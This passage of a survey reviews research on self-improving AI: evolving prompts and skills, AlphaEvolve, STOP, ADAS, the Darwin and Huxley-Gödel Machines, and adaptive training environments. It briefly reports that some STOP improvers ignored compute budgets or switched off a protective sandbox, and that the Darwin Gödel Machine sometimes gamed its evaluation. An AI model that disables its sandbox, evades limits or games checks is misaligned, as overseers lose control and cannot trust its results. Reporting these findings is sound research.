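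The judge was right only 72.7% of the time on the shopping tasks. When Ouyang and colleagues simulated judges that were 70% to 90% accurate, success rates hardly differed, although a perfect judge did best. Errors probably matter less here than in Huang and colleagues' experiments, where a wrong revision replaces a correct answer, because a wrong verdict only adds one doubtful note to a collection.

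### Do the lessons transfer?

A skill that helps on the task it came from may contain little more than that task's solution. *Learning by Doing* (November 2026) took skills from a "teacher" agent's runs and grouped tasks by how often the teacher had solved them. On one benchmark, skills added 17.0 points on tasks the teacher had solved in all four attempts, but only 0.6 on tasks it had never solved. On another, skills added 2.0 to 5.6 points on tasks the teacher had failed, which suggests some transfer.

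In *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?*, Piao, Wang and Chen (2026) compared six methods, including GEPA, on six benchmarks with the same model. They hid the test tasks until each method had chosen its final skill. Of the 36 resulting skills, 21 improved results on the training tasks. Five of those 21 kept the whole gain on new tasks of the same kind, 13 kept part of it, and three kept none. With ten of the 36 skills, the model did worse on the new tasks than it did without a skill.

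Many of the weak skills applied a fix for one task to every task. In one case, "create a summary file when one is required" became "always create one", which raised the training score by five points and lowered the test score by five. *GDPevo* (2026), a benchmark of business tasks, describes a similar case in which skills lost the conditions that limited when their rules applied. *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that moving a skill for handling PDF files from one job role to another lowered scores by 4.8 to 7.5 points.

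A lesson transfers better when the new tasks contain the problem it solves. In *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026), memory built from failures on 16 tasks raised success on 86 unseen tasks by 9 to 17 points. It gave no clear gain on a set of airline tasks where few such failures remained. In *PyRUA-REAL* (2026), a library of basic robot skills raised average success on eight new tasks from 21.3% to 40.0%, but three of the eight did not improve.

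Lessons can also help models other than the one that produced them. GEPA's prompts for the 8-billion-parameter model raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts evolved on GPT-4.1 Mini itself. *SkillGen* (2026) tested 120 transfers of skills between models and found that 70% did no harm and 42% raised scores by more than five points. The strongest models did not necessarily write the most useful skills. *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption* (2026) found that skills hurt performance in 25% of its comparisons, and in 47% of those on household tasks. In *Explore, Execute, Evolve* (2026), skills from GPT-6 Astra raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate on a real robot from 13.3% to 70.0%, although the test covered only 30 trials on easy tasks.

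Evidence is mixed on whether skills written by agents are as useful as those written by humans. In *SkillsBench* (2026), expert-curated skills raised scores by 16.6 points on average. *SoK* (2026) cites an earlier result from the same benchmark, in which models scored 1.3 points lower with skills they had written themselves than with no skills. But in *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026), an agent scored 51.9% with skills written by a different agent and 48.0% with skills written by humans.

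Piao and colleagues responded to the overfitting by keeping only a guide to writing skills. The model uses the guide to write a new skill for each task, then discards the skill. This method beat the best existing one on every benchmark, by 4.3 to 22.5 points. Some of the advantage may come from letting the agent check its output and retry once, which the other methods did not allow. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) similarly evolves the procedure that writes an agent's notes, which Han and colleagues would call revising the improver. It reports higher training accuracy than ACE with 4.8 times fewer attempts.

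### Compared with training the weights

A new note takes effect as soon as the model reads it, whereas SEAL had to fine-tune the model for each self-edit. Finding good text still takes time, because the agent has to run before anyone can see what helps. On AppWorld, ACE took about 2.6 hours and GEPA about 15.

Training is expensive at the start but doesn't lengthen later prompts, whereas the model has to reread a playbook on every call. Providers can reduce the cost of rereading by storing the processed form of text that stays the same, which cut ACE's input cost by 82.6% in a test with GPT-5.1. Text also helps only if the model can use it. Reflexion, for example, left one small open model's HumanEval score unchanged at 26%.

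Deleting a playbook entry removes that lesson and leaves the others in place, which is useful if the entry is wrong, outdated or private. Deletion is less complete if the agent has already written other entries that rely on the deleted one. Developers can also undo changes to a model's weights by restoring an earlier copy, but this discards everything the model has learned since.

People can read a prompt or a skill, unlike a change to billions of weights, but reading it does not reliably show what it will do. In Piao and colleagues' study, a language model that judged skills by their text alone ranked finished skills correctly in 86% of comparisons but was poor at predicting the effect of a single edit. Agrawal and colleagues also ran GEPA in reverse to search for prompts that lower scores without contradicting the task. Adding trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins to a plain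 instruction cut GPT-5 Mini's score on AIME 2025 from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model ended its responses with the placeholder from the instructions instead of an answer.

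## Language models that rewrite programs and agents, 2022 to 2025

GEPA evolves an agent's prompts. The same loop can evolve program code. A language model proposes edits that a programmer might plausibly make, rather than the random edits used in genetic programming.

### Evolution through Large Models

Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution through Large Models*, measured how much this helps. They used a "diff model", a language model trained on changes that programmers had saved on the code-sharing site GitHub. Each training example contained a file, the programmer's note about a change, and the change itself, so the model learned to turn a short request into an edit.

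Lehman and colleagues tested whether a single edit could repair a short function that should add four bits and return the remainder after division by two. They introduced up to five bugs: four misnamed variables and a three in place of the two. The success rate of random mutation fell exponentially with the number of bugs, and none of 100,000 random mutations fixed all five. If a random edit has a 1% chance of fixing any one bug, its chance of fixing all five is one in ten billion. The diff model, which had only 300 million parameters, could fix all five. Its success rate dropped mainly when the fifth bug introduced a second kind of error, probably because a model that corrects one misnamed variable tends to correct the others too.

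This test suits a language model because programmers often fix such errors. In the main experiment, the model wrote Python programs that design two-dimensional walking robots, a task absent from its training data. The evolutionary algorithm kept the best robot of each type, so unusual designs could survive alongside the fastest ones. Starting from one mediocre human-written program, it produced hundreds of thousands of programs for working robots. Lehman and colleagues then trained a new language model on these programs, and it learned to design a robot for a given terrain. They also fine-tuned the diff model on its own successful edits, which Han and colleagues would call revising the improver.

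### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind introduced FunSearch, which applied the idea to open problems in mathematics. People wrote most of a program and left one function for a language model to evolve. In the best-known case, the program searched a special kind of grid for the largest set of points with no three in a line, and the evolved function decided which points to try first. In eight dimensions it found a set of 512 points, beating the previous record of 496. The model did not have to be reliable, because ordinary code can check whether any three points lie in a line. Google DeepMind (2025) calls FunSearch the first demonstration that language models can help discover new and provably correct knowledge on an open scientific problem.

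Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, extended the method to much larger programs:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code that evolves | One Python function of up to 10–20 lines | Whole files of up to hundreds of lines, in any language |
| Time to test a program | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many processors |
| Outputs needed from the model | Millions | Thousands |
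| Language models | Small ones; larger ones did not help | Leading ones; better models give better results |
| Prompt | Earlier programs | Earlier programs with their results, plus background material |

A user gives AlphaEvolve a working program, marks the parts that may change, and supplies an evaluation function that returns one or more scores. The system then repeats a loop:

1. It picks a program to improve from its database, along with others that may offer ideas.
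2. It puts these programs and their results into a prompt.
3. A language model proposes specific replacements for pieces of the code. A fast Gemini model produces most of the proposals, and a stronger one contributes occasional better ones.
4. The system applies the edits and runs the new program on tests of increasing difficulty, stopping early if the results are poor.
5. It stores promising programs with their scores. The database keeps a variety of programs as well as the best ones.

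Novikov and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to evolve a program that searches for faster ways to multiply matrices. For two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers, the evolved program found a method with 48 multiplications. The standard method needs 64, and since 1969 the best method of this kind had needed 49. Across more than 50 other mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on about 75% and beat it on about 20%.

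Google also used the system on its own computers. One task was to choose a machine for each job that arrives in a data centre. If a machine runs out of processor capacity, its remaining memory is useless for new jobs, and vice versa. AlphaEvolve found a simple scoring rule:

$$\text{score} = -\left(c + m + \frac{m}{c} + \frac{c}{m}\right)$$

where *c* is the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job needs and *m* is the share of its free memory. The last two terms do the least harm to the score when *c* and *m* are equal. Suppose a job needs 2 processor cores and 8 gigabytes of memory. A machine with 4 cores and 16 gigabytes free scores −3, and one with 4 cores and 64 gigabytes free scores about −4.9. The job therefore goes to the first machine. On the second, it would leave 56 gigabytes of memory with only two cores to use them. Novikov and colleagues tested the rule on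 recent workloads that had played no part in the search. Google then adopted it in all its data centres, where it recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources.

AlphaEvolve also sped up an important calculation in the training of Gemini by 23% on average, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. Optimising this calculation had previously taken engineers months, and AlphaEvolve did it in days. It also removed unnecessary bits from a circuit in one of Google's AI chips, although other design software later found the same saving independently.

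AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so the training result is a small example of a system speeding up the production of its own successor. The effect on later improvements is probably slight, because training the next model 1% faster doesn't make it better at proposing edits. Ten such reductions in a row would cut training time by less than 10%. Novikov and colleagues call the gains moderate and estimate that each round of this feedback loop takes months.

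They also removed parts of the system to see which parts mattered. Results were clearly worse on both problems tested when the model received the same initial program every time instead of programs produced in earlier rounds. Results on matrix multiplication were also worse when the system used only a small model or stopped evolving the instructions in its own prompts. The gains therefore came from the search as well as the model.

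The method also works without Google's software. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine problems. But the method requires an evaluation function, which can be hard to write. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding the constraints and scores that would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

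### STOP: an improver that improves itself

AlphaEvolve improves programs that other people want to use. Eric Zelikman, who had introduced STaR, and several colleagues asked whether a program of this kind could also improve its own code. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, started with a short "improver" program I. It takes a solution *s*, a scoring function *u* and a language model L, asks the model for several better versions, and returns the one with the highest score:

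$$s' = I(u, s, L)$$

An improver is itself a piece of code, so it can also serve as the solution to improve. This requires a score for improvers. STOP uses the average score of the solutions that an improver produces over a set of tasks D:

$$\hat u(I) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(u,s)\in D} u\big(I(u,s,L)\big)$$

Each improver then writes its successor:

$$I_t = I_{t-1}(\hat u,\ I_{t-1},\ L)$$

The first experiment used a puzzle in which a program has to infer a hidden rule from examples, some of them wrong. With GPT-4, the average score on new instances of the puzzle rose over one to three rounds of self-improvement. The model never saw the puzzle while rewriting the improver, so it had to find better general search methods. Many rewritten improvers kept several of the best attempts and built on each, and some used a genetic algorithm.

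Average scores fell with GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, an open model. GPT-3.5 started with a higher score than GPT-4 (65% versus 61%), but only 3 of its 25 runs improved the score by at least 3%. Its ideas were often reasonable, but its code was too simple or wrong. It sometimes wrote an improver that replaced random pieces of text, which did little damage to short solutions but broke the longer code of the improver itself. If most proposals did harm, STOP could also select an improver that returned its input unchanged, and progress stopped. A self-improvement loop therefore needs a model that can already edit the loop's own code well.

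Zelikman and colleagues then took one of the better improvers that GPT-4 had produced and tried it on five other tasks. The table gives the scores in percent:

| Task | Starting solution | After the original improver | After the improved improver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring distances between strings | 43.9 | 44.3 | 56.7 |
| Assigning facilities to locations | 20.4 | 20.6 | 22.1 |
| 3-SAT, a logic problem | 0 | 21.2 | 75.1 |
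| Maxcut, dividing a network in two | 0 | 58.7 | 74.2 |
| The original puzzle without wrong examples | 50.0 | 59.3 | 81.7 |

This comparison comes close to what Han and colleagues require for L3, since both improvers started from the same solutions and the revised one improved them more. But it covers only one improver, chosen because it did well, and tests it on improving other programs. An improver can get better at that without getting better at rewriting itself.

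STOP also needed strict limits. When Zelikman and colleagues did not enforce a budget, improvers that ignored it scored higher and were selected. In a separate test, 0.42% of the 10,000 improvers GPT-4 proposed switched off a protective "sandbox", and a warning in the code did not reduce the rate. A flaw in one early scoring function let a program achieve an accuracy of over 1,000%.

### ADAS: one agent designs others

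STOP's improver handles one program at a time. In 2024, Hu, Lu and Clune, in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, used a language model to design whole agents. They build on Clune's earlier argument that learned designs eventually replace those made by hand. ADAS, short for the paper's title, is their name for the research area as a whole, and Meta Agent Search is their method. Each agent in it is a Python function that receives a task and returns an answer, and that can call a language model as often as it likes along the way. A "meta agent" writes these functions:

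1. It reads an archive of earlier agents and their scores, which may start with well-known human designs.
2. It describes an idea for a new agent, writes the code, and reviews it twice to make sure that the design is new.
3. The system tests the new agent on validation tasks. If the code fails, the meta agent can correct it up to five times.
4. The agent joins the archive with its score.

GPT-4 designed the agents, and the cheaper GPT-3.5 ran them. After 30 rounds on each subject, the best discovered agents compared with the best of seven human designs as follows:

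| Subject | Best human design | Best discovered agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 65.8 | 79.4 |
| Mathematics | 39.0 | 53.4 |
| Questions from many fields | 65.9 | 69.6 |
| Graduate-level science | 31.6 | 34.6 |

The differences in the last two rows are within the margin of error. Hu and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 lacked the knowledge to answer many of those questions, and that no arrangement of calls to the model could supply it. In reading and mathematics, the model more often made mistakes that an agent could catch by checking the model's work.

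The designs partly transferred to other subjects. An agent designed for one set of mathematics problems scored 69.5% on another, compared with 43.6% for the best human design. The mathematics agents also outperformed the human designs at reading comprehension, though not the agents designed for it. They showed no clear gain on questions drawn from many fields.

On visual puzzles from ARC, one agent discovered with GPT-3.5 scored 48.3% when it ran on Claude Sonnet, compared with 39.3% for the best human-designed agent. The 48.3% is probably somewhat too high, because Hu and colleagues used scores on the same 60 test puzzles to choose which agents to transfer.

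The archive let the meta agent combine ideas from earlier agents. In the ARC experiment, the best agent used several kinds of feedback that first appeared in rounds 5, 11 and 12, in designs that had not scored especially well. The meta agent itself never changed, but Hu and colleagues proposed that future work let it improve too.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) removed the separate designer and let each agent rewrite its own code. The agents already write software, so an agent that becomes a better programmer should also become better at improving itself. The name refers to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, but the new system uses tests instead of proofs.

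The first agent consisted of a fixed language model, a short prompt and two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and replacing whole files. Each iteration has five steps:

1. **Choosing a parent.** The system picks an agent from its archive, favouring those with high scores and few children. Every agent has some chance.
2. **Diagnosis.** The system shows a language model the logs of the parent's test runs, and the model proposes one new feature.
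3. **Self-editing.** The parent receives the proposal as a programming task and changes a copy of its own code.
4. **Testing.** The new agent first attempts ten tasks. If it can still edit code, it usually goes on to 50 more, and the strongest agents attempt a further 140.
5. **Retention.** The agent enters the archive if it runs and can edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

As a simplified example of the first step, suppose an agent's chance of selection is proportional to its score divided by one plus its number of children. An agent that solves 50% of tasks and has four children gets a weight of 0.10. One that solves 30% and has no children gets 0.30, so the system is three times as likely to choose it.

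Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 iterations on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified consists of real problems in Python software projects, and Polyglot has smaller tasks in several programming languages. The final agents could view parts of a file, replace specific text, make several attempts at a task and choose the best one. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved. Newer models score much higher on such tasks, so the differences between agents are more informative than the scores:

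| Test | First agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, same model as in the search (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 20.0 | 50.0 |
| SWE-bench, with o3-mini | 23.0 | 33.0 |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0 | 59.5 |
| SWE-bench, agent evolved on Polyglot | 20.0 | 24.5 |
| Polyglot, all tasks | 14.2 | 30.7 |
| Polyglot, agent evolved on SWE-bench | 14.2 | 28.9 |

The transfer to other models is good evidence that the new scaffold was better in general. With the first agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which suggests that the agent's crude tools limited the newer model. Transfer between benchmarks was uneven. The agent evolved on SWE-bench did almost as well on Polyglot as the one evolved there, but the agent evolved on Polyglot gained only 4.5 points on SWE-bench.

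The score on the Polyglot tasks used during the search rose from 14.0% to 38.0%, but the same agent reached only 30.7% on the full benchmark, so some of the gain on the search tasks was luck. The system also sometimes gamed its evaluation, which is known as reward hacking.

Zhang and colleagues tested two reduced versions of the system. In one, the first agent made all the edits, much as in Meta Agent Search. Scores improved at first, but the gains soon became small. In the other, the system kept no archive and always edited the latest agent that still worked, so one bad change made later progress harder. The full system beat both on both benchmarks. Its archive kept two agents that scored lower than their parents but were ancestors of the best agent on SWE-bench. A method that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

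The version with a fixed editor provides the more direct evidence about self-improvement, because it changes only which agent makes the edits. It levelled off early, which suggests that evolved agents were better at editing agents. But one run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and a lot of paid model use, so repeating such comparisons often enough to rule out chance is expensive.

The agents could not change the archive, the rule for choosing parents, or the weights of the language model. The fixed weights limited what any scaffold could achieve. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that a later system, HyperAgents, makes the procedure for modifying agents editable too.

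### The Huxley-Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine assumes that an agent with a high benchmark score will have good descendants. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) found that this is often wrong. An agent might score well because it retries each task many times, even though its code is so tangled that any further edit does damage. Another might have better tools for reading error logs, which help only a little at first but make each later change easier.

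In the following made-up family tree, each agent has attempted ten tasks:

```
First agent: 4 of 10
├── A: 6 of 10
│   ├── A1: 5 of 10
│   └── A2: 4 of 10
└── B: 5 of 10
    ├── B1: 6 of 10
    └── B2: 7 of 10
```

A solves more tasks than B, so a system that goes by individual scores would prefer to edit A. But both of A's children are worse than A, and both of B's are better than B. Wang and colleagues therefore rate an agent by its "clade", the biological term for an ancestor and all its descendants:

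$$\widehat{\text{CMP}}(a) = \frac{\text{tasks solved by the clade of } a}{\text{tasks attempted by the clade of } a}$$

CMP stands for clade metaproductivity, which Wang and colleagues define as the expected score of the best agent that will eventually come from *a*. The estimated CMP is 50% (15/30) for A and 60% (18/30) for B, so B now looks like the better ancestor.

For each agent, the system draws a random success rate that fits the results so far, then picks the agent with the highest draw. An agent with few results has a wide range of plausible rates, so the system sometimes picks it even when its estimate isn't the highest. Near the end of the budget, the draws vary less, and the system mostly picks from the best lines.

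The Huxley-Gödel Machine also separates the decision to create an agent from the decision to test one. The Darwin Gödel Machine tests each new agent on a batch of tasks, even if the agent fails the first nine. The Huxley-Gödel Machine assigns one task at a time and tests agents that have done well more often. It adds a new agent only when the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents. This allows about 16 agents after 100 tests and about 55 after 800.

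To check whether the clade estimate was useful, Wang and colleagues compared ratings with the best score that each agent's descendants achieved. They left out the branch with the best descendant, since otherwise the estimate would have contained the answer. A correlation of 1 would mean that the rating predicted the result perfectly:

| Rating | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.29 | 0.38 |
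| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 0.78 | 0.63 |

These figures give more weight to agents with more test results. Without the weighting, the advantage on SWE-bench shrinks to 0.51 against 0.41. The clade estimate also depends on an agent having descendants. For a new agent, it is just the agent's own success rate, so it can't identify a promising ancestor before that agent has been edited.

In a direct comparison, three systems started from the same agent and had up to 800 tests each. The third was SICA, an agent that *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes as editing its own full codebase, with the best version so far making the next change. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved and the processor time used:

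| System | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | Processor hours | Polyglot | Processor hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 40.0 | – | 20.3 | – |
| SICA | 50.0 | did not finish | 25.4 | 572 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3 | 1,231 | 27.1 | 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7 | 517 | 30.5 | 347 |

On SWE-bench, the lead over the Darwin Gödel Machine is only two tasks out of 60, which could easily be due to chance. The time saving is much larger, but some of it comes from running edits and tests in parallel without waiting, rather than from better choices of parent.

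Wang and colleagues also prove that a system with perfect knowledge of CMP could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine. The proof assumes that only the final agent matters, that tests are repeatable, and that searching for proofs uses no resources. The result helps explain why descendants are the right thing to measure, but a real system has only a rough estimate of CMP, based on a few dozen agents.

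A longer run with 8,000 tests on all of SWE-bench Verified raised the score with GPT-5 mini from 53.2% to 61.4%. Wang and colleagues then tried the resulting agent on 207 tasks from a related benchmark not used in the search. It solved 40.1% of them, 11 tasks more than the agent the search started from (34.8%) and one more than SWE-agent (39.6%), a leading human-designed agent running on the same model.

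## Environments that change with the agent, 2024 to 2026

The Darwin Gödel Machine and the Huxley-Gödel Machine kept rewriting their agents but tested them on a fixed set of benchmark tasks. An agent trained by reinforcement learning on a fixed set of tasks can learn from fewer and fewer of them as it improves. Since 2024, researchers have built environments for language-model agents that supply new or harder tasks as the agent improves, much as POET and PAIRED did for simulated walkers and mazes.

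### Why a fixed set of tasks stops teaching

GRPO, which R-Zero used, compares a model's attempts at the same task and makes the better ones more likely. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, give the "advantage" of attempt *i* as

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma + \delta}$$

where *r* is the attempt's reward, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and δ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose the model tries a task eight times and earns 1 for each success and 0 for each failure:

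| Successes out of 8 | Average reward | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | – |

If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every advantage is zero and the task gives the model no reason to change.

If a model solves a task with probability *p*, the chance that eight attempts include at least one success and one failure is 1 − *p*⁸ − (1 − *p*)⁸. This is 94% when *p* is 30%, but only 8% once training has raised *p* to 99%. For a task that the model solves once in a thousand attempts, it is less than 1%. Training on a fixed set of tasks therefore leaves fewer tasks that the model can learn from, and the hardest ones may never become useful.

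### WebRL: new tasks from failed ones

Researchers training web agents also had too few tasks to begin with. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *WebRL*, trained open models on WebArena's simulated websites, for which only about 1,000 training tasks with demonstrations existed. The models first learned to imitate demonstrations. They then went through eight phases of reinforcement learning, each with four steps:

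1. A language model writes new tasks based on ones that the agent failed earlier.
2. The agent's critic, a network that estimates the chance of success, scores each new task from its starting page. WebRL keeps those with scores between 0.05 and 0.75.
3. GPT-4o removes tasks that are impossible on these websites.
4. The agent attempts the remaining tasks, a trained judge decides which attempts succeeded, and the results update the agent.

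The new tasks could be easier, clearer or harder versions of the failed ones. In one, the agent had to find the purchase dates of the eight most valuable pending orders in a shop, and in another it had to compare the largest pending orders with the largest completed ones. To limit forgetting, training penalised large departures from the previous phase's policy and replayed some of the agent's earlier successes.

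On 165 test tasks, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters succeeded 4.8% of the time before training, 20.6% after imitation and 42.4% after WebRL. DigiRL, a reinforcement learning method that uses a fixed set of tasks, reached 30.3%. The two methods use different learning rules, so WebRL's new tasks may explain only part of the gap. In a more direct test, Qi and colleagues kept WebRL's learning rule but gave the agent only the tasks from the first phase. The agent improved more slowly and levelled off at a lower success rate.

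The judge was right only about 80% of the time, and its errors gave the agent the wrong reward. GPT-4 was less accurate, at just over 70%.

### RLVE: harder problems after each success

*RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) needs no such judge because ordinary code can generate and check its problems. Its 400 hand-built environments include sorting, Sudoku and integration. Each has a difficulty level, which for sorting sets the length of the list.

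The code has two advantages over the model. It can run a sorting program, while the model has to work out the order in text. Checking can also be much easier than solving. For example, the code can choose a function, differentiate it and give the model the derivative to integrate, so the code never has to integrate anything itself.

RLVE keeps a separate range of levels, from ℓ to *h*, for each environment:

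1. Training starts with both ends of the range at level 0.
2. For each new problem, RLVE picks a level from the range at random.
3. It counts the attempts at level *h* and how many were correct. After enough attempts, it raises *h* by one if the model's accuracy has reached a threshold, such as 90%. It then restarts the count, whether or not the level rose.
4. If the range has become wider than a set number of levels, *d*, RLVE raises the lower end to ℓ = *h* − *d* + 1.

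With *d* = 4, a model that passes level 6 moves from levels 3–6 to levels 4–7.

Zeng and colleagues compared this rule with three fixed ranges, training a 7-billion-parameter model on either sorting or multiplication. With levels 0–1, the model eventually mastered all the problems, so the share with mixed results fell to zero. When the range included levels that the model could not master, some problems remained useful, but far fewer than with RLVE. RLVE did about as well as training on levels 0–20, or better, even though the test problems came from that same range.

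A single fixed range of levels works even less well for many environments at once. After 400 training steps on 256 environments, the highest level reached varied from 0 to 12 across environments. Four models all did better when trained with RLVE than when trained with a fixed range of 0–20 for every environment.

Increasing the number of training environments from 1 to 4, 16 and then 256 also steadily improved results on 50 environments that the models had never seen. One environment can already generate unlimited problems, so the improvement came from having more kinds of problem.

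Zeng and colleagues then trained a later version of the *ProRL* model on all 400 environments. Its average score on six reasoning benchmarks rose by 3.37 points after about 1,100 GPU hours, compared with 0.49 points after 3,600 GPU hours of continuing its original training. This is good evidence that the model could still learn, but the new training changed both the kinds of problem and how difficulty was set, so the comparison doesn't show how much each change contributed.

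### GenEnv: a task writer that aims for 50%

RLVE requires a person to define what "harder" means in each environment. In *GenEnv*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) instead trained a second language model to find the right difficulty. This model, which they call a simulator, writes tasks and a way to judge the answers. It does not imitate a website or a household.

After the agent has attempted a batch of related tasks, the simulator's reward depends on the share p̂ that it solved:

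$$R_{\text{env}} = \exp\!\big(-\beta\,(\hat p - 0.5)^2\big)$$

where β sets how quickly the reward falls away from 50%. With β = 10, for example, a success rate of 50% earns 1, 40% earns 0.90 and 20% earns 0.41. The simulator then trains on its own tasks, with more weight on those that earned more. GenEnv leaves out batches in which the agent's success rate was below 40% or above 60%, so this filter probably does much of the work. The agent trains on the same attempts with GRPO.

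Guo and colleagues justify the 50% target by proving that the strength of the learning signal is roughly proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest at *p* = 0.5. Their proof covers a simpler learning rule that, unlike GRPO, does not divide by the standard deviation. In GRPO, this division makes the average squared advantage 1 in every mixed group (one with both successes and failures), so difficulty matters mainly through how often a group is mixed. With eight attempts, that is 99% of the time at *p* = 50%, 90% at 25% or 75%, and 57% at 10% or 90%. Avoiding the extremes is therefore probably more important than aiming for exactly 50%.

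The agent initially solved 13.8% of the generated tasks, but its success rate rose and stayed between about 40% and 60% for most of training. Across five benchmarks, the average score of a 7-billion-parameter model rose from 33.0 to 53.6. Most of the gain came from ALFWorld (14.2 to 54.5) and BFCL (7.0 to 41.8). Guo and colleagues scored these two benchmarks one step or turn at a time, which is easier than completing a whole task without a mistake. On TravelPlanner, the score rose only from 14.3 to 16.6.

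The GenEnv paper also compares ways of producing extra training data on BFCL, a test of calling software functions. GenEnv reached a validation score of 0.458, compared with 0.438 for training on a fixed dataset generated by Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model. That dataset was about 3.3 times the size of the original training set. GenEnv also did 12.3% better than a version in which the simulator kept writing new tasks but was never trained. Both versions supply new tasks, so this comparison isolates the effect of adjusting the difficulty.

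An agent can succeed at a task half the time and still have nothing to learn from it. Suppose the agent must convert 03/04 to a full date but has no sample records. It can only guess whether the day or the month comes first, so it may be right half the time no matter how much it trains, and the simulator would keep getting its highest reward for this task indefinitely.

### Making environments in bulk

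An agent that works at a computer's command line, or terminal, needs files, programs and a way to tell whether it has finished. Gandhi, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Endless Terminals*, automated the construction of such environments. A date-conversion task could go through their four stages as follows:

1. **Writing the task.** A language model writes an instruction, such as "convert every date in customers.csv to the form 2026-04-03". It also writes hidden notes with the exact contents of the file and the correct result.
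2. **Building the starting state.** The model writes tests for the starting state and a recipe for a container, an isolated workspace with its own files and programs. If a test fails, perhaps because customers.csv is missing, the model sees the error and corrects the recipe. After three failed rounds, the system discards the task.
3. **Writing the checker.** The model writes tests for the finished job. These must fail in the starting state, since otherwise an agent could pass by doing nothing.
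4. **Discarding unsolvable tasks.** OpenAI's o3 attempts the task 16 times. The task survives if at least one attempt passes the tests.

The last stage discarded about half of the candidates and left 3,255 tasks. Training on them raised a 7-billion-parameter model's success rate on similar unseen tasks from 10.7% to 53.3%. On TerminalBench 2.0, a set of harder tasks written by people, the rate rose only from 2.2% to 3.4%, or about one more task out of 89. A model that had already learned from a stronger model's examples improved more, from 1.1% to 6.7%.

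Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that the fourth stage limits the tasks' difficulty to what o3 can solve. On about half of the surviving tasks, o3 succeeded in all 16 attempts, so an agent of its ability would get no learning signal from them. *SETA* (2026) describes a larger collection of over 4,500 terminal environments, partly made by altering existing ones while controlling their difficulty and diversity.

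### When is it co-evolution?

In RLVE, WebRL and GenEnv, the agent's results affect its later tasks, whereas Endless Terminals can keep adding tasks but doesn't choose them based on what the agent does. Li and colleagues similarly distinguish "scaling-driven" evolution, which adds more varied environments, from "difficulty-driven" evolution, which matches environments to the agent's ability. The two approaches are compatible, and RLVE's results suggest that both help.

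Zong and colleagues set a formal requirement for co-evolution. At least two parts of the system, *x* and *y*, must change, and each must put evolutionary pressure on the other:

$$x^{t+1} \neq x^t, \qquad y^{t+1} \neq y^t, \qquad x \leftrightarrow y$$

An agent and its environment co-evolve only if each changes in response to the other, so exchanging information is not enough. If an agent learns from a fixed test suite, only the agent evolves. If engineers add tests every month without looking at the agent's results, both change, but the agent has no influence on the tests.

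Liu and colleagues classify co-evolution by when the agent and environment are updated. In asynchronous co-evolution, the two take turns updating, and the result of each update guides the next. For example, the system might generate tasks from the agent's failures, train the agent on them and then look for new failures. In synchronous co-evolution, both sides learn within the same training cycle, from shared experience or linked objectives. A single model can also play both sides, as in Self-Play SWE-RL, where the model inserts bugs into real software and then repairs them, and both roles train the same weights.

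Applied to the methods in this section, and to PAIRED for comparison, the two surveys give different answers:

| Method | How the environment responds to the agent | Liu and colleagues | Zong and colleagues' requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endless Terminals | It does not | Not co-evolution | Not met |
| RLVE | Raises the level after enough correct answers | Not co-evolution | Arguably met |
| WebRL | Writes tasks based on failures | Not co-evolution | Met |
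| GenEnv | Trains the task writer on the agent's success rate | Asynchronous | Met |
| PAIRED | Trains the maze designer on regret | Synchronous | Met |

Liu and colleagues place the first three under "environment orchestration", which covers building, checking and scheduling large collections of tasks. Their distinction by timing is also sometimes unclear. GenEnv updates the agent and the simulator in the same round from the same attempts, which fits their description of synchronous co-evolution better than the asynchronous category they chose.

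When the agent and its environment take turns updating, the agent may spend a long time on tasks designed for an earlier version of itself. Updating both together avoids this delay, but each then has to learn while the other keeps changing.

### Faulty checkers, unrealistic tasks and narrow training

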